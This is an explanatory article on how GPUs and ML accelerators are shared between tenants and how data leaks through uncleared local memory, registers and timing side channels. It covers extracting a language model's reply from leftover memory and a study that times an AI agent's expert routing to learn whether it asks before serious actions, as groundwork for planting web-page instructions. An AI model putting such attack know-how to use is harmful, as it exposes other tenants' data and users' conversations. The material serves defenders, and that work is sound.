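# Data leaks and hardware flaws on shared GPUs and other machine-learning accelerators

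## How a GPU is shared and what its users have in common

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. In 2006 NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a programming framework that opened its chips to general computation, and the hardware turned out to be well suited to the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. GPUs, Google's TPU and other chips that do this kind of parallel arithmetic for machine learning are called accelerators.

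Accelerators are expensive, and a single workload often leaves much of one idle, so operators put several workloads on the same chip. The owners of these workloads are called tenants when they have no reason to trust one another. Their workloads are co-resident if they run on the same device at the same time or one just after the other. Researchers have shown that one tenant can sometimes read or infer another's data, corrupt its memory, or leave code behind for the next tenant. The risk on a given machine depends mostly on which parts of the hardware the tenants share.

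### One request, from the server program to the chip

When someone sends a question to a chatbot whose language model runs on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, an ordinary program on the server's CPU receives it. That program owns a GPU context, which is roughly the GPU's equivalent of a CPU process and has an address space, memory allocations and a place in the scheduler's queue.

The program then follows a routine that Gu, Levine and colleagues describe in *Behind Bars*. It reserves space in device memory, the GPU's own large memory, and copies its data there from the server's main memory over the PCIe bus, which links the card to the rest of the server. Then it launches a kernel, a function that the CPU program calls and the GPU executes (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The launch specifies how many threads to start and how to group them into blocks. CUDA's runtime library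 passes the request to the driver, the operating system's software for controlling the GPU, and the driver sets the blocks up on the hardware. For a chatbot, the model's weights are normally in device memory already, so the program copies little more than the question. A long series of kernels then produces the answer, and the program copies it back to main memory. The program releases its device memory when it no longer needs it, but this does not by itself erase the data.

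The H100 has 132 compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and each runs threads in groups of 32. A thread keeps the numbers it is working on in registers. Threads in the same block can also exchange values through local memory, a small, fast on-chip memory that they share while the kernel runs. NVIDIA calls this "shared memory". Each compute unit also has a private L1 cache. Behind the L1 caches is an L2 cache that all compute units share (50 MB on the card that Gu and colleagues tested), and behind that is the card's 80 GB of device memory. A load from the L2 cache finishes much sooner than one from device memory. Any program can time its own loads, and much of what tenants can learn about each other comes from this difference.

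The addresses in a kernel's instructions are virtual. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how NVIDIA GPUs translate them into physical addresses. For each context, the driver writes a separate page table, which is a tree of four or five levels. The entry at the end of a branch contains the number of a physical page and a few flags that mark, for example, whether the page is read-only and whether it is in the GPU's memory or the server's. The GPU's memory management unit translates the address on each access. Going through every level each time would be slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in a dedicated cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB).

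Page tables are the main barrier between tenants. A kernel can't address another tenant's data because its own page table has no entry that leads there. But the page tables themselves sit in device memory, and Lin and colleagues found that the driver can place them among ordinary user data. Anything that can change bits in that memory can therefore change the page tables that keep tenants apart.

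### Five ways to share

Kubernetes, the software that most often distributes containers over a cluster, by default gives a container an entire physical GPU even if it needs only a fraction of one, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* (GKE is Google's managed Kubernetes). Containers share a GPU only if the operator chooses to allow it.

The simplest way to share a GPU is time slicing. The hardware scheduler on an NVIDIA GPU already gives each context a slice of time in turn, so under Kubernetes the administrator only has to advertise one GPU as several. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) explains that the GPU gives every process an equal share of time, so a container that starts more processes gets more of that time.

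Vendors describe the protection offered by time slicing differently. NVIDIA writes that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* likewise warns that pods sharing a GPU have neither memory nor compute isolation. Google, however, says that time slicing provides software-level isolation of address spaces, performance and errors. Most likely, the companies mean different things by "memory isolation". Each process has its own page table, so a neighbour can't simply read its arrays, but there is no hardware partition between them. Nor is there a limit on each process's share of device memory, as Google also says, so one tenant can use all of it.

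With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), several processes, called clients, run on the GPU at the same time. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes fully separate address spaces, but kernels from different clients may run on the same compute unit. A fatal fault in one client stops all the clients on that GPU, and the error message does not identify which one failed. An MPS server normally accepts clients from only one user account. Another mode accepts several accounts, but NVIDIA states that it removes isolation between users. MPS is therefore meant for cooperating processes, but Lin and colleagues mention container deployments that use it to run different users' kernels side by side. A newer MPS feature, MLOPart, presents one recent GPU as several smaller devices. It resembles a hardware partition, but NVIDIA says that it does not enforce strict memory or performance isolation.

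Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) does divide the hardware. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, the H100's predecessor. According to NVIDIA's MIG *Concepts* page, a 40 GB A100 has eight memory slices and seven compute slices, which an administrator can combine into up to seven instances. The smallest instance gets 5 GB of memory, a seventh of the compute units and an eighth of the L2 cache. According to NVIDIA's MIG *Introduction*, each instance has its own path through the memory system: ports on the on-chip crossbar, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. That list does not include the TLB or the PCIe bus, and researchers have since measured leaks between instances. An administrator can also split an instance into several compute instances, which have separate compute units but share the instance's memory, so tenants placed in them are less isolated from each other than tenants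 in separate MIG instances. AMD's MI300X has a comparable mode called Core Partitioned X-celerator.

With a virtual GPU, the tenant's virtual machine sees what looks like a whole card, while a manager on the host maps it to part of a real one. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPU product describes a time-sliced kind, where the virtual machines take turns on all the compute units, and a kind that sits on a MIG instance. On the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition cards, several virtual machines can also take turns inside one MIG instance. Every virtual GPU gets a fixed amount of device memory that stays reserved until the operator destroys that virtual GPU, so a tenant can't use up the others' memory as it can under plain time slicing.

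Lastly, a provider can give each tenant whole GPUs in a server that holds several. No other tenant's kernels run on those GPUs during the rental, but the tenants still share the server, including its power supply and often the links between the cards. When the rental ends, the provider rents the same cards to someone else.

| Resource | Time slicing | MPS | MIG | Time-sliced virtual GPU | Whole GPU per tenant |
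|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units, registers, local memory, L1 cache | Common, in turns | Common, at the same time | Separate | Common, in turns | Separate |
| L2 cache | Common | Common | Separate slices | Common | Separate |
| Device memory | Common pool, no limits | Common pool, optional limits | Separate slices | Fixed share each | Separate |
| Page tables | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
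| TLB | Common | Common | Not among the parts NVIDIA lists as separate | Common | Separate |
| PCIe link | Common | Common | Common | Common | Own link, common server |
| Firmware on the GPU | Common | Common | Common | Common | Same card goes to the next tenant |
| Driver or manager on the host | Common | Common | Common | Common | Common for containers, separate for virtual machines |

A virtual GPU with its own MIG instance belongs in the MIG column. Providers' advice matches the table fairly closely. Microsoft, for example, recommends MIG for production workloads on its Kubernetes service and time slicing for experiments.

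### Three levels of privilege

The component that sets up a GPU's page tables and partitions is not the one a CPU programmer would expect.

A tenant's own code, meaning the program on the CPU and the GPU kernels it launches, has the least privilege. The kernels can access only the virtual addresses that the driver has mapped for them. The driver has more privilege and runs inside the host's operating-system kernel. It allocates device memory, writes the page tables, switches between contexts and passes commands to the card. Lin and colleagues call a party privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver can, such as reading any address in device memory or issuing control commands.

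The remaining level is on the card itself, where NVIDIA GPUs have a small control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), that runs its own firmware (software below the operating system). *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, explains that the firmware files come with the driver and take over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to do on the CPU. NVIDIA says it moved these tasks for speed, since the GSP is closer to the hardware. GPUs of the Turing generation (2018) and later use the GSP by default. Updating the driver therefore also replaces part of the software on the GPU, which the operator can't inspect in the same way as a program on the server.

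A tenant's initial privileges depend on the type of rental. Tenants in containers share the host's driver and cannot control it. A tenant whose virtual machine has a whole GPU passed through to it installs and controls the driver, so only the card's firmware and hardware are at a more privileged level. This arrangement separates tenants more strongly but also gives each one more power over the device, which matters when the next customer gets the same card.

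### The attacker, and four kinds of harm

Most of the research assumes that the attacker is a tenant without special rights who can run GPU code of its own choosing. On most systems that is easy to arrange. Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) point out in *Whispering Pixels* that modern operating systems don't treat access to the graphics libraries as a privilege, so any application may send programs to the GPU. The attacker may also write the GPU's machine instructions by hand to do things that the compiler would never produce, which doesn't require an administrator's password either. However, the attacker normally lacks an administrator's tools. NVIDIA's profiler, for instance, can count requests to the L2 cache, but Gu and colleagues note that it typically needs privileged access, so the attacker has to rely on timing its own instructions.

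Researchers often also assume that the attacker has some knowledge. Pustelnik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which neural network the victim runs and has a copy of it. These conditions are easy to meet for a popular open model but much harder for a company's private one, so a successful attack on an open model does not directly show that a private model is vulnerable.

What such an attacker can do falls into four kinds of harm, which need different defences.

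An attacker's kernel may read data left behind by another user's kernel. For example, when a chatbot's kernel finishes, its last values stay in the chip's registers or local memory. If the attacker's kernel runs next on the same compute unit, it can copy those values before writing any of its own and recover part of the chatbot's answer to someone else. Clearing the memory between kernels prevents this.

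An attacker may infer data from side effects without reading the victim's memory. It can repeatedly time the same memory load, which takes longer when the victim is busy. The pattern of busy and quiet periods shows how long the victim's chatbot took to answer, and so roughly how long the answer was. Clearing memory does not prevent this, so the operator has to separate the hardware the two share or make the timings too coarse to be useful.

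One tenant of a shared GPU may corrupt another tenant's memory. Reading some rows of a memory chip repeatedly and very fast can flip a bit in an adjacent row. If that row holds the weights of another tenant's image classifier, the classifier begins to give wrong answers, and its owner has no obvious reason to suspect another tenant.

An attacker may instead leave code behind. A customer rents a server, replaces the firmware on one of its control processors, and gives the server back. The provider wipes the disks and rents the server out again, but the altered firmware is still running when the next customer uses it. Of the four methods, only this one can affect a victim who arrives weeks later.

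A timing leak is a side channel when the victim reveals information unintentionally, and a covert channel when two programs use the same effect on purpose to communicate. One program loads the hardware heavily to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, and the other reads the message by timing its own work. This can be a threat in itself if a malicious program has access to secrets but no network connection, and a partner elsewhere on the chip has one. More often, researchers build covert channels to measure how many bits per second an effect can carry. These rates are for a sender that deliberately makes its signal clear. An ordinary victim will usually reveal far less, and the attacker has to decode it without the victim's help.

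### Who the neighbours are

Users who share a GPU in a public cloud are not always strangers. Pustelnik and colleagues cite Google's Kubernetes service as letting up to 48 tenants share one GPU, but Google's page describes containers on GPUs attached to a single customer's cluster. Those containers may belong to the customer's staff, or to its clients if it sells a service on top, and the customer decides whether they may share. Unrelated customers share hardware on servers with several GPUs and on single cards divided with MIG, which NVIDIA markets to cloud providers for keeping their clients apart. Google offers MIG partitions on current hardware up to NVIDIA's B200 and GB200, according to Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs*.

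Laboratories and universities share GPUs to save money. *Efficient Access to Shared GPU Resources* (2023), from the particle physics laboratory CERN, benchmarks time slicing and then MIG for CERN's Kubernetes clusters. AWS suggests time slicing for development environments where several users share a GPU. These users have accounts and a common employer, so malice is less likely than in a public cloud. But one stolen password puts an outsider on the same chip, and the sharing mode in use is often the one in which users have the most of the GPU in common.

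On a phone, the tenants are apps, which all share a single GPU. It draws the screen and also runs the neural networks for face recognition or voice processing. The operating system has extensive protections to keep one app from reading another's files, but the phone's owner has no setting to divide the GPU between apps, even between a banking app and a game from an unknown developer.

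## Checking whether memory is cleared between workloads

Values stay in released memory until something overwrites them. On a CPU this rarely matters, because the operating system guarantees that a process finds only zeros in newly allocated memory. Many GPUs have lacked that guarantee, and on these a kernel that reads new memory before writing to it gets the previous workload's data. This leak is simple to exploit because the memory has already been allocated to the attacker, who doesn't need to get past the page tables or interpret timings.

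Data from an earlier workload can remain in device memory, local memory or registers. Researchers have found each of these left uncleared on at least one GPU, and clearing one does not clear the others.

### Device memory

Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani reported in *CUDA Leaks* (2013) that device memory, local memory and registers all leaked data between processes on NVIDIA GPUs. Zhou, Diao and colleagues showed in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) that an attacker could rebuild parts of a user's work from device memory alone, on AMD and NVIDIA cards. Their attacking program ran under an ordinary account and copied memory that other programs had just released. They recovered pieces of a Gmail inbox, with senders' names and the beginnings of subject lines, from Google Chrome, which draws web pages with the GPU. They also recovered readable lines of a PDF from Adobe Reader.

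Zhou and colleagues also tested the case in which each tenant rents the whole card. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, gave an AMD card to a victim's virtual machine, which loaded 29 photographs and shut down. An attacker's virtual machine then received the same card and recovered 25 of the photographs completely and two in part. The attacker had recovered all 29 when both ran on one ordinary machine, and they attributed the difference to the delay in switching virtual machines. The card kept its power throughout. Restarting the physical server would have reset the card's memory, but switching virtual machines does not restart the server.

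Those cards and drivers date from around 2015 and may not represent a current data centre, but the same kind of fault has appeared since. In February 2025 AMD disclosed in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* that its Linux drivers did not clear device memory sufficiently, so a malicious process could read what another had left on the same GPU (CVE-2024-36353). The fix is in the Linux kernel from version 6.10 and in AMD's own Linux driver for Radeon cards from version 25.10.1. According to AMD, its Instinct data-centre accelerators, from the MI100 to the MI300X, never had the flaw. It did affect Radeon cards and the graphics built into many Ryzen processors, which a small laboratory is more likely to share.

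### LeftoverLocals

On 16 January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination did not clear local memory between workloads. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), who did the work, also describe the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, in a paper with the same title.

A kernel reserves local memory when it launches, and programmers use this memory for values that many threads need repeatedly. No GPU standard guarantees that the contents survive after the kernel ends, but the affected GPUs did not reliably erase them. Most GPUs run one kernel to its end before starting the next, so an attacker's kernel that runs next on the same compute unit can read the victim's last values. Reading uninitialized memory is an error, but GPUs neither check for it nor log it, so the victim has almost no way to detect the leak afterwards.

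The reading kernel needs only a common framework such as OpenCL, Vulkan or Apple's Metal, and can be fewer than ten lines long. Sorensen and Khlaaf think an amateur could steal the data, although making sense of the stolen values takes more skill.

A canary test can show which GPUs leak. One program, the writer, fills all of local memory with a known value, the canary. A second program, the listener, belongs to a different user. It reserves local memory, writes nothing there, and copies out whatever it finds. If the canary reliably turns up in the copy, the GPU has leaked data from one user to the other. On a server, the two programs can run in separate containers. On a phone, they can be two apps that the tester switches between.

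Sorensen and Khlaaf report testing 11 devices from seven vendors, but their lists name 14. Eight of the 14 leaked: an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air, an M2 MacBook Air, three AMD GPUs, and two Android phones with Qualcomm chips. An NVIDIA RTX 4070, a small Intel computer, and a Motorola phone with an Imagination GPU returned only zeros. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener found nonzero values but never the canary, and Arm's engineers concluded that the values did not come from another process.

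The Arm case shows that odd values alone don't prove a leak, which is why the test uses a canary. A clean result applies only to the device tested. The Motorola phone passed, but Google then told the researchers that it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs.

### From leftover numbers to a chatbot's reply

The demonstration that made LeftoverLocals well known ran on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card. The victim was chatting with WizardLM, an open seven-billion-parameter language model, through the open-source program llama.cpp. The attacker ran a separate process on the same card.

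The card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one kernel can leave behind at most about 5.5 MB. The model has about 33 layers, and each runs a matrix multiplication that fills local memory again. Over all the layers, that comes to about 181 MB, which Sorensen and Khlaaf report as the leak per query. This figure covers only one pass through the model, but a language model makes one pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a long reply gives the attacker many more chances to read leftover data.

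About half of the leftover data is model weights, some 80 MB per pass, and the rest is layer inputs. This is only a fragment of the total, because many layers have hundreds of megabytes of weights and inputs. But it should be enough for an attacker to recognise a published model and then download its complete weights. The researchers assumed that recognising the model would be straightforward.

The attacker then targets the last layer, which computes *y = Wx*, where *x* is the output of the earlier layers, *W* is the layer's weight matrix, and each entry of *y* is the score of one possible next token. *W* is about 128 MB, far too large to steal from local memory, but the attacker already has it from the public model. *x* is only about 4 KB, and a fast routine keeps all of it in local memory during the computation because every entry of *y* requires multiplying *x* by a different row of *W*.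 The attacker copies *x*, multiplies it by *W*, and gets the token that the victim's model has just produced. Repeating this at every pass lets the attacker follow the reply as the model generates it.

The result has several limits. The first is that Sorensen and Khlaaf attacked a modified version of llama.cpp. The program's own routine for this multiplication stored partial sums in local memory, so an attacker could not read *x* directly from there. Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with a more conventionally optimised routine, which other software may well use. They say that a more complex calculation would have achieved the same against the original routine, but they did not carry it out.

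The attack also requires an open model, because the attacker needs the weights to turn a stolen *x* into text by this method. But a private model's data is still in the same uncleared memory.

Finally, the copy of the reply contained errors. A token appeared twice when the scheduler ran the attacker's kernel twice in a row, and a token was missing when the kernel ran too late. Sometimes the attacker mistook other data for the last layer's input and got a junk token. Sometimes the input was slightly corrupted and gave a related word, such as "Facebook" where the reply probably named another company. The researchers call the copy highly accurate but give no error rate. A few wrong words would still seldom hide the subject of a conversation.

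*LeftoverLocals* reports the leak on multi-user Linux servers, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers. It describes large clouds as probably safe, partly because they seldom share a GPU between customers and partly because virtual GPU products divide the card physically. The second reason is weak for time-sliced virtual GPUs, because they share local memory. AMD's bulletin on LeftoverLocals, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on its MI210 and MI300X accelerators, so virtual machines evidently did not provide enough protection on those cards.

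The attack was more limited on phones and in browsers. On iOS and Android, the researchers could not keep a listener running in the background while another app used the GPU. The listener had to share the screen with the victim's app or come to the front quickly afterwards. In browsers, the WebGPU framework sets local memory to zero before a web page's kernel can read it, and a listener written for WebGPU read only zeros even on GPUs that leaked through other frameworks. This protection slows kernels, and Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that a compiler bug could undo it.

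### Registers

Pustelnik and colleagues reported in the same month that registers could also hold leftover data. They found the flaw on a MacBook Air with the M1 chip, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070. The compilers on these devices never produced a program that read a register before writing to it, so the attacker has to alter the machine instructions by hand, which makes the attack harder than LeftoverLocals.

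On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a new kernel could read whatever the previous one had left in its registers. The NVIDIA card leaked only values that the victim had just written to memory. These can still include a neural network's intermediate results, because the frameworks PyTorch and tinygrad run each layer as a separate kernel, which has to write its results to memory for the next layer to use.

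The researchers attacked GPT-2, an early open language model from OpenAI, on the NVIDIA card. GPT-2 begins by turning each token into a vector and adding another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, there are 51,463,168 possible sums, and anyone who has the model can calculate them in advance. Sixteen consecutive leaked values were enough to identify the sum, and with it the token. The lookup took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer, using a table that covered only the first 30 positions. The researchers report no wrong or missing tokens. They expect the method to work on much larger models, since these begin with a similar step, but GPT-2 is the only language model they attacked.

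A single run of an image classifier on the Samsung phone leaked up to 44.4% of the output of one filter in its first layer, and parts of the original picture were visible in the leaked data. As a covert channel with a cooperating sender, the registers carried up to 413 megabits per second on an Apple GPU, 241 on the NVIDIA card and 19 on the phone. These rates are far higher than a timing channel usually offers, because the receiver reads the data directly.

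One study found no leftover data in an NVIDIA card's local memory, while another found that an older NVIDIA card leaked data through its registers. An operator who has confirmed that a GPU clears its local memory still has to check whether it clears its registers.

### Three ways to clear

It is best for the driver or the hardware to clear local memory, rather than the tenants' own code, and no other kernel must be able to run between the victim's kernel and the wipe. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD GPUs on Linux did wipe local memory after a compute kernel, but it used a second kernel that had to wait in the queue. An attacker's kernel could run before the wipe and read the memory. Two of the AMD GPUs that failed the canary test were running Mesa.

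AMD's later remedy closes this gap with a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a small GPU program called a "cleaner shader" also wipes local memory. The mode covers both graphics and compute work. On a partitioned GPU, the administrator can enable the mode for individual partitions, so a partition with one trusted user can avoid the overhead. The administrator can also run the cleaner manually, for example when a user logs out of a machine that people use one at a time.

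The mode is off by default, and its main drawback is lost parallelism. AMD expects the slowdown to grow with the number of processes that would otherwise have run together, and expects a smaller loss from the clearing itself, but gives no percentages. An operator whose users seldom overlap should lose little performance, while one who shares a GPU to run many small jobs at once loses most of the benefit of sharing. The driver clears only between processes, so if a service runs kernels from several customers inside a single process, it clears nothing between them.

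Administrators should also check which isolation setting is active. In May 2025, AMD's developers added an option to the Linux kernel that isolates tasks without running the cleaner shader. With that option active, processes take turns, but each may still be able to read data left by the previous one.

Users who can't wait for a vendor's fix can have each of their own kernels overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. However, a compiler may delete those instructions because nothing reads the zeros. Programmers can mark the memory so that the compiler keeps the instructions, but checking the result is hard because GPU programs are often compiled only when they run, and few tools can inspect them. Most of the kernels in a machine-learning program also come from libraries that its owner did not write. Trail of Bits therefore expected many users to find this remedy difficult.

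Pustelnik and colleagues report that the same approach works for registers on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs but not on NVIDIA's. They also considered having the operating system inspect each GPU program and reject any that reads a register it has not written to, but this would need a fast new disassembler inside the operating-system kernel. The cleaner solution is for the firmware to erase registers when it assigns them to a GPU program, but only the vendor can make that change.

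### Which products have a repair

For AMD hardware, "repaired" means that the operator can switch on the clearing mode. This mode also addresses the register leak, which AMD tracks as CVE-2024-21969. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised on 23 February 2026, lists the versions that include the mode. The table combines that list with what vendors told the researchers in late 2023 and early 2024. ROCm is AMD's software platform for computing on GPUs.

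| Hardware | Local memory | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI300X, MI300A | Optional clearing from ROCm 6.2.4 | Same mode |
| AMD Instinct MI210, MI250 | Optional clearing from ROCm 6.3.1 | Same mode |
| AMD Radeon RX 5000 to 9000 series on Linux | Optional clearing from driver 25.10.1 (May 2025) | Same mode |
| AMD Radeon RX 7000 and 9000 series on Windows | Optional clearing from driver 25.6.1 (June 2025) | Same mode |
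| AMD Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 series on Windows | Listed only as planned for October 2025 | Same mode |
| Apple A17 and M3 | Apple confirms a fix | Apple was working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Apple M2 | Still leaked in January 2024 | Apple was working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware 2.07 repairs some devices | Qualcomm was working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Imagination | Fixed in driver kit 23.3 (December 2023) | Not tested |
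| NVIDIA | NVIDIA reports no leak | NVIDIA was working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Arm | Arm reports no leak | Not tested |

Virtual machines on AMD cards need a separate fix on the host. AMD released a driver for the MI300X in May 2024, and a new driver and firmware for the MI210 in June 2025. For several older data-centre cards, such as the Radeon PRO V620, AMD still directs customers to its engineers. According to Phoronix's *AMD Graphics Driver Prepares For Per-Queue Resets & Process Isolation*, AMD submitted the clearing mode for Linux kernel 6.12, so a machine with the 6.10 fix for device memory may still lack that mode.

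The entries for Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA are more than two years old and may not reflect later fixes. An operator who depends on one of these GPUs should ask the vendor about the exact model and driver version. Operators can also check local memory themselves with the test programs that Sorensen and Khlaaf published. The test should run between two accounts or containers configured like the tenants', with the clearing mode on if it will be on in service, and the GPU leaks if the canary appears. The test should be repeated after each driver update. Registers are harder to check because ordinary GPU source code never reads a register that it has not written to, so most operators will have to rely on the vendor's answer.

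## Judging what timing reveals when processes share one GPU

Clearing memory doesn't prevent timing leaks. Two programs on one GPU compete for the compute units and caches, so an attacker can time its own kernels thousands of times and look for patterns in the delays the other program causes. Page tables don't prevent this either, because the attacker uses only its own addresses.

The delays mean little by themselves, so the attacker first runs the programs it suspects the victim of using, records the delays each one causes, and trains a classifier to match new recordings to the known ones. Researchers call this fingerprinting. This preparation explains most of the high accuracy figures in this field and most of their limits.

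### Performance counters

GPUs count events such as cache misses, memory reads and stalled instructions so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that these counters also reveal what another process on the same GPU is doing. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) describes the work at greater length.

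On the NVIDIA cards the researchers tested, a program could read only the counters for its own kernels. But when a neighbour's kernel pushes the attacker's data out of the L2 cache, the attacker's next read of that data misses and raises its own miss count. The researchers' spy program launched hundreds of short kernels that exercised the caches and arithmetic units, and read the counters after each one. Meanwhile, the victim trained a small neural network whose input layer had between 64 and 65,536 neurons. The best classifier identified the size of that layer with a precision of 88.6% (the share of its answers that were right). The victim was a benchmark program, and the researchers call the attack a proof of concept.

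A second leak comes from an NVIDIA function that any program can call to see how much device memory is free. A browser allocates and frees memory in a pattern that depends on the page it draws, so a spy program that polled this function could tell 200 websites apart with about 90% accuracy.

NVIDIA responded by reserving the counters for privileged users. Wei and colleagues got around this restriction in *Leaky DNN* (2020). As Kim, Lim and colleagues recount in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), the attacker installed an older driver, from before the restriction, in its own virtual machine on a shared GPU. The attacker then recovered design choices of three neural networks, the most complex being the image classifier VGG16, while another virtual machine trained them. These networks are tiny by today's standards, but the workaround still matters to anyone who lets tenants choose their own driver.

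### Delays at context switches

Under time slicing, a program that gets the GPU back after another's turn can learn two things from the interruption.

A process's first kernel may run slowly because a neighbour has pushed the process's data out of the cache, and it stays slow until the data is back. Naghibijouybari and colleagues saw this delay change with the neural network the neighbour was running. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes *Leaky DNN* as using such delays to recover the dimensions of a network's layers.

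The program can also measure how long another process held the GPU, and Kim and colleagues built their attack on this. Their probe is a single-threaded kernel that runs an empty loop, so it uses almost no cache or memory. They found that three NVIDIA consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, all limit a time slice to about 2 milliseconds, and the loop lasts slightly longer. The GPU's scheduler therefore interrupts the loop once, gives the victim a turn, and then finishes the loop. CUDA's timing functions measure from the start of the loop to its end, including the victim's turn. The attacker subtracts the time the loop takes on an idle card to get roughly the length of that turn.

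That length varies because a program with only half a millisecond of work gives up its turn early. By repeating the probe, the attacker gets a long series of turn lengths that follows the victim's work through the layers of a network. For instance, the pattern for VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, takes longer to repeat.

Because the probe barely touches the caches, partitioning them or restricting the counters does not stop it. A monitor that looks for unusual numbers of cache misses probably wouldn't detect it either. Under MPS, two compute programs run at the same time instead of taking turns, and the probe revealed nothing about a compute victim. But a browser that draws through a graphics interface can't join MPS, so it still takes turns with the MPS programs, and the attack still works on it.

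### Prime+Probe

Prime+Probe can show roughly which data the victim used, as well as how busy it was. It relies on how caches store data. A cache is divided into sets, and the address of each piece of data determines which set it can go into. Each set holds up to a fixed number of blocks, called lines. When a set is full, a new line replaces an old one.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker fills a set with its own data (the "prime").
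2. It waits while the victim runs. If the victim reads anything that belongs in that set, the cache has to evict one of the attacker's lines.
3. The attacker reads its own data again and times each read (the "probe"). A slow read means that the line has gone and that the victim probably used the set. If all the reads are fast, the victim left the set alone.

Researchers have used this method on CPUs for years. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered it impractical against a GPU's data caches, because so many threads share such small caches that noise would hide the signal. Others have since made it work. Kim and colleagues list an attack, launched from a web page through WebGPU, that recovered the secret key of an encryption program running on the same GPU.

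*SLAC* (Xu, Roy et al., 2026) applies the method to Apple's M1, where the CPU and GPU share one memory and the last cache in front of it. This cache holds 8 MB, in 4,096 sets of 16 lines. The attacker is an ordinary CPU program and needs no access to the GPU. Data that the CPU loads goes into the CPU's own caches and reaches the shared cache only when it overflows from them, so the attacker has to load somewhat more data than the shared cache holds, which takes about 7 milliseconds. The victim's GPU kernels load data directly into the shared cache, where the attacker can detect it.

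In a faster version of the attack, a GPU kernel does the filling in 0.7 milliseconds and the CPU still does the timing. Xu and colleagues got their best results with this version, which, unlike the CPU-only one, needs GPU access. With a cooperating sender, it carried 400 kilobits per second, compared with 62.5 for the CPU-only version.

### From the name of a program to its weights

The easiest thing to learn is which program is running. With the time-slice probe, Kim and colleagues identified which of 200 websites Chrome was loading 92.1% of the time. A model owner is more likely to worry about an attacker learning a network's design. In the same study, the victim trained one of 20 known image classifiers, and the attacker identified which one with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines how often the attacker's answers are right with how many of the true cases the attacker finds.) The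 score was 94.0% when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used, and 94.8% when the attacker had used them. The attacker could only choose from known networks, so if the victim had designed a new one, the attacker would have learned only which known network it most resembled.

Timing can also distinguish two configurations of the same model. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, language models that can send messages or delete files for a user. The instructions at the start of an agent's prompt may tell it to ask the user before taking a serious action, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker planning to plant malicious instructions on a web page would want to know which agents don't ask.

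The model in their test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, with many small sub-networks and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The approval rule influences how the model processes every later token, so the rule affects which experts the router picks, even when the wording of the task is the same. The software in the test ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of GPU work, so the same task took a slightly different time under each rule, and a neighbour could measure the difference with Kim and colleagues' probe.

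In their largest experiment, with 120 scenarios on one A100, Fu and colleagues identified the rule in 94.2% of cases (95% interval 90.4% to 97.5%). They were right 88.8% of the time even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so timing can reveal an agent's rule when its visible behaviour does not. They did not test whether knowing the rule makes a later attack on the agent more likely to succeed.

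The test conditions favoured the attacker, which knew the exact task and the order of the requests, had the same model and software, and had already timed both rules on the same GPU. No third program was running. The probing also raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. An operator who tracks response times would see this slowdown, though on a time-sliced GPU it could look like ordinary load from another program. A gentler probe raised the median to only 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

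The time-slice probe can measure a chatbot's response time, which roughly indicates the length of its reply. Using only the attacker's own timings, Fu and colleagues' detector found the beginning and end of all 96 requests in a recording.

Xu and colleagues tried to recover the text itself. A language model starts on each token by looking up a row of numbers in its embedding table. On the M1, each row fills a particular group of cache sets, so Prime+Probe shows which group the model read. The CPU-only attacker picked the right group in about 99% of steps. But many tokens share a group, because there were only 128 groups for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 256 for the smaller GPT-2 Medium. They tracked the 3,000 most common tokens, which leaves about 23 candidates per group in TinyLlama and 12 in GPT-2 Medium. The attacker then runs its own copy of the model and chooses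 the candidate that best continues the text so far.

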